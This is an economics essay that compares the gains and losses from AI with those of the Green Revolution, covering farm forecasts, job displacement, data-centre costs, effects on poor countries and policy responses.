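### Monsoon forecasts and advice for farmers

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts of the monsoon to 38 million farmers by text message. According to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, the forecasts correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's northward progress. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* cites an earlier experiment in about 250 villages as evidence that farmers change their plans when they get an accurate local forecast. Nobody seems to have compared the incomes of farmers who received the 2025 messages with those of similar farmers who did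 not.

The economist Michael Kremer, quoted by Precision Development, thinks the forecasts probably earned farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spent. That is plausible because text messages are cheap. If it cost 5 cents to reach a farmer, an average gain of $5 would be a return of $100 per dollar. But if only one farmer in ten read the message and acted on it, each of those farmers would have to gain $50 to produce that average. Most of the people reached can therefore gain little even when the return on spending is very high.

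Wrong forecasts also do harm. In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, the plant scientist Arun Shanker warns that farmers who sow too early because of a bad forecast can lose their seedlings and have to sow again. Suppose a farmer gains 1,000 rupees in a year when the forecast is right and loses 2,500 in a year when it is wrong. On average, he gains 300 rupees a year if the forecast is right 80 percent of the time, but loses 50 if it is right only 70 percent of the time.

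An experiment in 250 villages also can't show what happens when millions of farmers respond to the same message. If they all plant more rice, the price may fall, and some of the gain will go to people who buy rice.

More evidence exists on digital advice in general, though most of that advice does not come from AI. *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?* (Vota, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Robert Beach and colleagues in which such advice raised farmers' incomes by an average of 6 percent, although five of the ten studies of income found no significant change. Vota argues that farmers gain more from a service that brings them a second buyer, because advice alone leaves them selling to the same trader on the same terms.

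Advice may also be useless to farmers who can't afford to follow it. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) describes a hypothetical Kenyan farmer whose phone correctly identifies the caterpillars eating her maize and recommends a spray she can't pay for. She is like the small farmers who knew about the new seeds but had no credit for fertiliser.

### What AI is worth to its users

Economists can also ask people how much they would need to be paid to give up a service. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this approach in 2025 and found that the average American user would want about $98 to go without generative AI for a month. With 82 million users, that adds up to roughly $97 billion a year. The method sensibly compares generative AI with the alternatives, because people who lose a chatbot can still use a search engine or ask a friend.

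The weakness of measuring benefits by what people would pay is that people can value something that harms them or others. A student might pay $98 to avoid writing essays and learn less. In the trial by Li and colleagues, students were about 16 times as likely to say the AI had improved their course as to say it had made it worse. Yet AI had no detectable effect on the scores students gave in ordinary course evaluations. The universities could have learned from a survey about AI that students liked it, but they needed the exams to find out whether students had learned more.

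### Forecasts of lives saved

The largest benefits claimed for AI depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expects it to prevent or cure most infectious diseases and cancers, and hopes for a second Green Revolution in farming.

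Amodei compares powerful AI with a world in which human researchers make the same discoveries without it, but decades later. The benefit of AI is therefore the years gained, not the whole discovery. If AI compresses 50 years of progress evenly into five, a treatment that was two years away arrives about 22 months early, and one 40 years away arrives 36 years early. Most of the benefit comes from distant discoveries, whose dates are the hardest to predict.

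For example, suppose a disease kills 600,000 people a year. Human researchers would find a cure in 2070, but AI arrives in 2030 and finds it in 2034. Only the first row of the table credits AI with all the lives the cure saves this century. Each later row keeps the other assumptions of the rows above it.

| How we count | Deaths averted |
|---|---|
| Every death the cure prevents from 2034 to 2100 | 39.6 million |
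| Only deaths in the 36 years gained | 21.6 million |
| Half of the patients have no clinic that can offer the cure until 2054 | 15.6 million |
| Simpler drugs would have halved deaths from 2050 anyway | 10.2 million |
| AI also causes 50,000 deaths a year from 2034 to 2070 | 8.4 million |

These numbers are invented, but the same corrections apply to any real forecast. In this example, the first figure is almost five times the last.

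Amodei's critics have most reason to question his assumption about how long treatments will take to reach patients. He is optimistic because vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox and have nearly eradicated polio. He hopes that within five to ten years of powerful AI, people in poor countries could be healthier than people in rich countries are today. But smallpox is a favourable example, since one cheap dose protects a person for years. Cancer patients need hospitals and repeated treatment, much as farmers who planted the new seeds needed water and credit every season. Amodei also expects faster clinical trials, arguing that trials are slow mainly because most drugs have small effects. He may be right, but places like rural Zambia would still need more clinics to deliver the drugs.

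Someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs a different comparison, between AI now and AI somewhat later. If AI arrived a year later in the example, the cure would come about a year later too, and nearly 300,000 more people would die without it. All of them would be patients who have clinics, because the others can't get the cure until 2054 in either case. The delay would also prevent 50,000 deaths from AI, and more if developers used the time to make it safer. It would still need a strong justification, but the lives lost by delaying the cure would number about 300,000, not 10 million.

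Advocates should therefore say how much later a discovery would have come without AI, and subtract the harm AI does. As with the infant studies, they should not subtract the same harm twice, because a trial that compares all deaths already includes any deaths the AI's mistakes caused.

### Where critics go too far

Critics often expect the people who gain first from AI to keep their advantage. They can point to the stronger pupils in Sierra Leone, or to OECD figures showing that 96 percent of farmers in Australia use digital tools but only 12 percent in Chile do. allAfrica's *AI Offers Promise for Agriculture, but Smallholder Farmers Risk Being Left Behind* (2026) warns that without reliable electricity, internet access and credit, AI could reinforce inequality between farmers.

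The warning is reasonable, but a gap in the first years is weak evidence of a gap in later years. Within about ten years, small farmers in the Tamil Nadu villages caught up with larger ones in planting the new rice. Early adopters of AI may also lose their advantage as it spreads. An AI tutor that helps one applicant get into a selective university can't help every applicant get in.

We should also compare AI with the advice people get now. According to Pethe, government farm advisers reach 10 percent of India's farm households, and large farmers are 22 times as likely as farmers with less than a hectare to see one. A free AI service in local languages could favour better-off farmers and still be much fairer than the current system.

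People who start behind may not catch up, however, even after they adopt the technology. Small farmers in Tamil Nadu adopted the seeds but later went into debt to deepen their wells. If AI tools become free but the best results still require a good teacher or an expensive subscription, some groups may benefit less than others even if they use AI just as much. Researchers can find out whether this happens only by surveying the same people repeatedly.

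Critics also tend to generalise from local studies. The blog post *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026) cites the Maryland trial in arguing against the push to bring AI into schools. But that trial tested one chatbot at one university, and few of the students used it. Even a perfect local trial can be misleading about national effects. In India, for example, better harvests held back industry in some districts while national income rose. Similarly, an AI tutor might lower grades at one university yet raise them across a country if it mainly helps pupils who have no qualified maths teacher. It might also raise scores in trials but do little nationally because most schools never use it.

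National effects will be harder to measure for AI than they were for seeds. New seeds arrived at different times for different crops, which gave economists a comparison, but ChatGPT became available in most countries at once. Governments and universities can recreate that comparison by introducing AI in some places before others, in random order. The University of Maryland did something similar when its provost asked for a trial before offering the chatbot to all 40,000 students.

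## Who may bear the costs of AI and which policies would change that

The Green Revolution is an uncertain guide to who will gain and lose from AI because the two differ in several ways. For example, a farmer who had dwarf wheat could grow his own seed for the following year, but most people who use ChatGPT depend on the company that runs it.

| | New wheat and rice | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can users copy it? | Yes, by saving seed | Only if the developer releases the model |
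| Demand for labour | Mostly rose, though tractors replaced some workers | Seems to fall in some jobs and rise in others |
| Work affected directly | Farming | Most office work, and some work elsewhere |
| How it spreads | One crop and region at a time | To most countries at once, though organisations adapt slowly |
| Who owns it | Public and charitable centres, which gave it away | Mainly a few companies in the United States and China |

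People who lose one job need another, so it matters how many kinds of work a technology affects. In Tamil Nadu, men who left farm work could find jobs in weaving, trade or nearby towns, and the new seeds did not threaten those jobs. If AI reduces hiring in most offices at once, office workers will have fewer jobs to move to.

### Copying AI or renting it

Most people rent the best AI by paying a subscription or a fee for each use. The company that provides it can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. Farmers who grow hybrid maize are in a similar position, because they have to buy new seed every year.

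An open-weight model is the nearest counterpart to shared wheat seed. The weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and adapt it. Open models can also help people who don't use them, by limiting what companies can charge for other models. Suppose a company's AI would save a clinic $1,000 a month. If the clinic had no alternative, the company could charge almost $1,000. But if an open model would save the clinic $800 and cost $100 to run, the clinic could gain $700 without the company, so the company could charge no more than $300.

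Open models differ from seed in several ways. A small farmer could plant saved wheat in the field he already had, but a large open model needs expensive chips and a reliable power supply. Many users therefore rent access even to open models, though they can choose between suppliers. Building the next generation is also much harder. National programmes could cross IRRI's rice with local varieties and produce something better than either. A university can adapt an open model cheaply, but it can't afford to train a new one that competes with the best, so it depends on developers continuing to release theirs. A company may stop when that no longer suits its business.

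Copying AI models also carries a danger that copying IR8 seed did not, since the seed could only be used to grow rice. Someone who downloads a capable model can remove its safeguards and use it for fraud or cyberattacks, and nobody can recall the copies.

### Call centres

Customer service is one of the first jobs that people expected chatbots to take. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that the world's call centres employed 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after growing in every earlier quarter since 2009.

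The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but the timing alone is weak evidence that chatbots caused it. Comparing call centres with other office work provides stronger evidence. In middle-income countries, employment in the two grew at a similar pace before ChatGPT, but call-centre employment has since stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. AI is a plausible reason for the gap, though anything else that affected call centres in particular could also have caused it.

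Employment in the Philippines seems to contradict this. The country's contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J. C. Punongbayan. Both findings can be true if companies are moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones, and AI may even help them do so. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. It also cites an economist who thinks AI is now making it easier to trade labour across borders.

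Punongbayan points out that the industry's growth in the Philippines doesn't rule out job losses from AI, because the industry might have grown faster without it. He cites a study in which an AI assistant let customer support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. At that rate, 87 people can do the work of 100. To keep all 100 employed, cheaper service would have to bring in 15 percent more work. The Philippines could win that work from other countries, but not every country can do this at once.

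Some people who leave call centres are probably worse off. Of those who move to other jobs, half go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay, according to Revelio Labs. Only 10.8 percent reach technical support, software and similar jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. The figures don't show how many people left because of AI, or how leavers fared before chatbots.

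### First jobs

Employers can shrink an occupation without dismissing anyone by replacing only some of the workers who leave. If an occupation has 1,000 workers and 80 leave each year, employers can cut employment by 5 percent in a year by hiring 30 people instead of 80, which leaves newcomers with 62.5 percent fewer openings.

This may be happening in the United States. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects another year of little hiring and few layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.03 percent in November, the lowest since January 2025, according to *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026).

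The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human work, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers.

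Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same problem in unemployment. They studied Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Their unemployment rate was not unusually high for the season, and it had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking did not change this result.

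Both studies could be right. Imagine 100 young workers, 40 in exposed jobs and 60 in others. If five of them take an unexposed job instead, the numbers become 35 and 65. Exposed employment has fallen by 12.5 percent and other employment has risen by about 8 percent, so exposed employment is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace, even though nobody is unemployed. The 19 percent gap also exaggerates the decline in exposed jobs, much as comparing rice with taro can exaggerate the gain from new rice. The five workers may still lose if they earn or learn less in the jobs they took.

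Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms, but it shrinks when they account for education, and part of it predates generative AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes another possible explanation, that young people lose most in any general hiring slowdown. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Danish study that found no extra decline in early careers at workplaces that had adopted AI, and American evidence that firms using an AI coding assistant hired more junior software engineers.

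Freelancers have less protection from a sudden change, because their clients can stop placing orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent. A translator can't usually become a machine learning programmer in a few months, so the fall in demand hurts translators even if total freelance work holds steady.

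Fewer first jobs could also leave firms short of experienced people later. In an experiment, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that managers were more willing to use AI in place of a new junior employee when the task was less complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. People usually learn to do complex tasks by starting with simple ones. A firm that pays to train a junior may lose that person to a competitor, so each firm has an incentive to leave the training to others.

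### Electricity and water near data centres

AI can also raise people's electricity bills when a data centre opens nearby. If the local utility has to build new power lines and does not charge the data centre for all of them, other customers pay the rest. For example, if the upgrade costs $50 million a year, the data centre pays $30 million, and 500,000 households share the remaining $20 million, each household pays $40 more a year. But if the grid has spare capacity, the data centre's payments can help cover the grid's fixed costs, and everyone else's bills can fall.

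American evidence is mixed on whether data centres raise electricity prices. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that set what power stations are paid for being available. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for 2025–26 to data centres. Yet researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. Those states may have had spare capacity that they have since used up. Many data centres do work unrelated to AI, so AI accounts for only part of either effect.

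Water is a smaller problem nationally. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023. Farmers and others in Punjab pump about 400 times as much groundwater each year. But a large data centre can still strain a town's water supply if it draws on a small aquifer in a dry summer.

### Could AI make poor countries poorer?

The largest losses might fall on whole countries. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI may reduce demand for the cheap labour and natural resources that many poor countries sell. Meanwhile, a few dominant companies in rich countries could collect much of the profit.

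They begin with a simple model in which rich countries combine their own skilled labour (L) with imported natural resources (N):

world output = L^γ × N^(1−γ)

In competitive markets, skilled workers receive a share γ of output and the countries that export resources receive the rest. Suppose γ is 0.80 and output is 100, so the exporters get 20. AI raises output to 110 but also makes resources less important, so γ rises to 0.85. Rich countries' income rises from 80 to 93.5, but the exporters now get 15 percent of 110, or 16.5, so they lose in absolute terms.

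Rich countries could pay the exporters 3.5 and still be 10 better off than before, so the change passes the compensation test. Within one country, a government could tax the winners to pay the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that there is no world government to do this across borders, and that national governments put their own citizens first.

One test of how a technology affects workers is whether employers would want more or fewer of them at the old wage. If they want fewer, wages fall or people lose their jobs. By this test, the new seeds helped labourers wherever they added more weeding and harvesting work than tractors saved. AI could reduce demand for office workers in Manila, though employment there has grown so far.

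The model shows only that poor countries could lose. In the example, exporters lose only if their share falls from 20 percent to below about 18. If it stays at 20, they gain as much as everyone else. Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to reduce overall demand for energy and other resources, although they knew that data centres use a lot of power. If data centres instead raise demand for copper and gas, some exporters will gain. The model also leaves out the direct benefits of AI to poor countries. A country with few doctors may benefit more from cheap medical advice than one with many.

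Many of the poorest people work on small farms or in informal trades, where chatbots can replace little of their work. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) argues that AI could still harm them. If lenders, insurers and buyers rely on AI that needs digital records, a street trader without any could lose access to credit and customers even though her work is as useful as before. Being refused a loan also keeps her from building a record, which makes the next refusal more likely. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis. Banks also favoured large farmers during the Green Revolution, but small farmers in Bangladesh could often borrow from informal lenders. It is not known whether traders shut out by AI would have a similar alternative.

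### Acemoglu's call for a Green Revolution in AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks governments and researchers can change how AI affects workers. In an article for Project Syndicate, he argues that large technology companies design AI to replace labour, which makes it a poor fit for countries where labour is plentiful and capital is scarce. He compares this with farm research in rich temperate countries, which often produces seeds that do badly in the tropics. He calls for "a Green Revolution for AI", in which developing countries set their own goals and international organisations help to pay. The results might include tools that help teachers, nurses and small farmers do more.

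Acemoglu gives the historical basis for this in *Technology and inequality in the past and the future* (2023), a lecture about rich countries after the Second World War. Machines replaced many workers, but technology also created new tasks for people, and unions and minimum wages helped workers share the gains. He thinks the new tasks and these protections were both necessary. If employers can only automate, a higher minimum wage gives them another reason to do it. He credits public research funding with encouraging the new tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's jobs declined mainly where AI replaces human work, which gives some support to his distinction between technology that replaces workers and technology that creates tasks for them.

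His account of the Green Revolution is less reliable. He writes that most of the intellectual leadership came from developing countries, and he credits IR8 to two Indian scientists, De Datta and Khush. But two Americans, Peter Jennings and Henry Beachell, bred IR8, and American foundations paid for most of the work. De Datta tested how best to grow it, and Khush joined IRRI only in 1967, after IR8's release. National programmes did breed most of the 8,000 varieties that followed, so the Green Revolution is better described as a partnership than as an effort led mostly by developing countries.

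General-purpose AI is also harder to direct than plant breeding. A rice breeder can choose to work on drought tolerance instead of yield. But an employer can use the same language model to help call-centre workers or to replace them, and decides which after the developer has finished. Public money could still pay for tools for village clinics, but it wouldn't stop a bank from using other models to cut staff. Taxes and labour laws would affect the bank's decision more directly.

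### How quickly institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) agree that AI will transform society but expect people and organisations to set the pace. For example, if AI finds a promising drug in a week, clinical trials may still take years. They ask whether regulators could make trials faster. They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to protect them from AI.

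In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. The farming record supports their main point that adoption lags invention. Seeds that did well on research plots took years to reach most farmers, and seeds from the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA) struggled where farmers lacked credit and buyers. Slow change gives workers time to retrain or retire.

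Even if AI spreads slowly on average, however, it can cause quick losses for some people. A hospital may take ten years to change how it treats patients, while a publisher stops hiring freelance translators within a month. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and stresses the urgency of governing AI. A more specific objection is that criminals can use a new model on the day they get it, without waiting for hospitals or regulators, so harm could spread faster than benefit. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by calling for more resilience, meaning defences that limit damage when something goes wrong.

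### Sharing models and computing power

The free seed of the Green Revolution is a good precedent for public AI research. The international crop centres cost close to $1 billion a year, a tiny fraction of their estimated benefits. A government could spend that sum on work the leading AI companies neglect, such as collecting speech data in languages whose speakers have little money, though it would not be enough to keep up with those companies. Sorghum growers did not get high-yielding varieties until the 1980s because breeders had started with other crops. Without public funding, speakers of small languages may face a similar wait for AI that works in their languages. A public laboratory should release such tools openly when they pose little danger, and test more capable models before release because it cannot take them back.

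An open model is of little use without computers to run it, much as new rice was of little use without water. Governments could buy computing time and share it among universities, hospitals and small firms. In West Bengal, cheaper water slightly raised output even on farms that the tenancy reform did not cover. But such a scheme can go wrong, as India's fertiliser subsidy did when richer states collected more of it. Fixed allowances for users who could not otherwise afford computing would avoid this better than a discount for everyone. Unlike Punjab's free electricity, they would also discourage waste.

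*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. It contrasts obstetric forceps with the three-point seat belt. The Chamberlen family in London kept their forceps secret for more than a century, while mothers and babies died whom the forceps might have saved. Volvo let other manufacturers use its seat belt design without payment, and the design has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

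Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give several grounds for the claim, including human rights, the luck of where people are born, and the fact that inventors build on knowledge from all over the world. They concede that the argument from human rights weakens once people's basic needs are met. They name possible ways to share AI, such as open release, free access and public services, but leave the design to others.

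The Green Revolution shows that countries can share a technology even when they are unwilling to share much money. Donors have funded the crop centres since 1971, partly because it cost them nothing when another farmer copied the seed. Sharing AI tools would be a realistic start, but it would not compensate someone in Manila who lost her job. Korinek and Stiglitz propose international tax rules that would let countries tax digital companies on sales within their borders. That would raise money where the losers live, if the companies' home countries agreed.

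### Paying the losers and charging for damage

Korinek and Stiglitz think governments can tax many of AI's winners without discouraging much useful work. If automation raises the return on capital, the owners of capital gain even if they did nothing to cause the increase. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose a wealth tax and a universal basic income in case AI causes mass unemployment.

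A basic income would need far larger gains than AI was producing in 2024. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to American users that year. Even if the government could have collected all of it, each adult would have got only about $370 for the year. If AI did replace most workers, output would probably be much larger and a basic income more affordable, at least in countries that could tax the companies. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that poor countries are less able to redistribute income. They suggest spending on schools and infrastructure, which would create jobs and help more people use AI.

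For now, support for people who lose work for any reason seems more practical. A graduate whom nobody hired can't prove that AI was the cause, just as a labourer in 1975 couldn't prove that the new wheat had lowered his wages. But many unemployment schemes exclude people who have never had a job, who may be losing the most. Punongbayan suggests paid apprenticeships, which would help newcomers and preserve a route into skilled work. Payments to people are also likely to do less damage than payments that keep a particular job or crop going. India's guaranteed price for rice, for example, kept farmers growing it as water ran short. Governments should set an end date for any temporary subsidy, because the people it benefits will organise to keep it.

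The evidence from farming is clearest for charging companies for the costs they impose on others. Indonesia halved its pesticide applications after it banned many products and began to phase out subsidies, and its harvests kept growing. A utility could make a data centre pay for the power lines it needs and sign a long contract, so that households don't pay if it closes early. A water charge that rises in dry months would encourage companies to build elsewhere or use less water for cooling.

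O'Neill and colleagues would go further and cap total resource use, because efficiency gains can lead people to use more. If each AI answer needs half as much electricity but people ask for three times as many, total use rises by 50 percent. A cap would prevent this, but it could also block a valuable use of AI while leaving less valuable uses of electricity uncapped. Charging everyone who pollutes or uses scarce water would avoid singling out AI.

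### Catastrophes that have not happened yet

None of these policies deals well with the possibility that someone uses AI to start an epidemic, or that people lose control of an AI system and it does enormous harm. The Green Revolution offers little guidance here because its worst crop failures, though serious, were limited in area and people could learn from them. Planthoppers destroyed about 275,000 hectares of Indonesian rice before Suharto changed the policy. A government can't learn this way if the first catastrophe is too large to recover from.

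An average over past years is also a poor measure of a rare risk. Suppose AI saves a million lives a year but carries a yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 100,000 lives a year, fewer than AI saves. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 10 million a year, more than AI saves. But the probability of four years without a catastrophe is 99.96 percent in the first case and 96 percent in the second, so the four years since ChatGPT's release are very weak evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

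The risk may also be changing. AI models are becoming more capable, so years of little harm from weaker models are poor evidence of how much harm stronger ones could do, just as growing a rice variety through several wet years shows little about how it copes with drought.

Opinions about the size of the risk vary widely. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which about two-thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, while 38 percent put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10 percent or more. These estimates are judgements, not measured frequencies. Engineers can't assess a new dam by counting its past collapses, so they test the materials and work out how it could fail. Developers and governments can likewise test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, or whether it evades controls in a simulated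 task.

A company worth $1 trillion cannot fully compensate people for $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Governments would have to act beforehand, for example by requiring tests and good security.

Someone could justify stopping almost any technology by inventing a probability that it will cause a large enough disaster, and people would die if stopping AI delayed cures. The case for a precaution is therefore strongest when it requires little sacrifice or has other benefits. Quicker detection of new diseases, for example, would save lives even if nobody ever used AI to start an epidemic.
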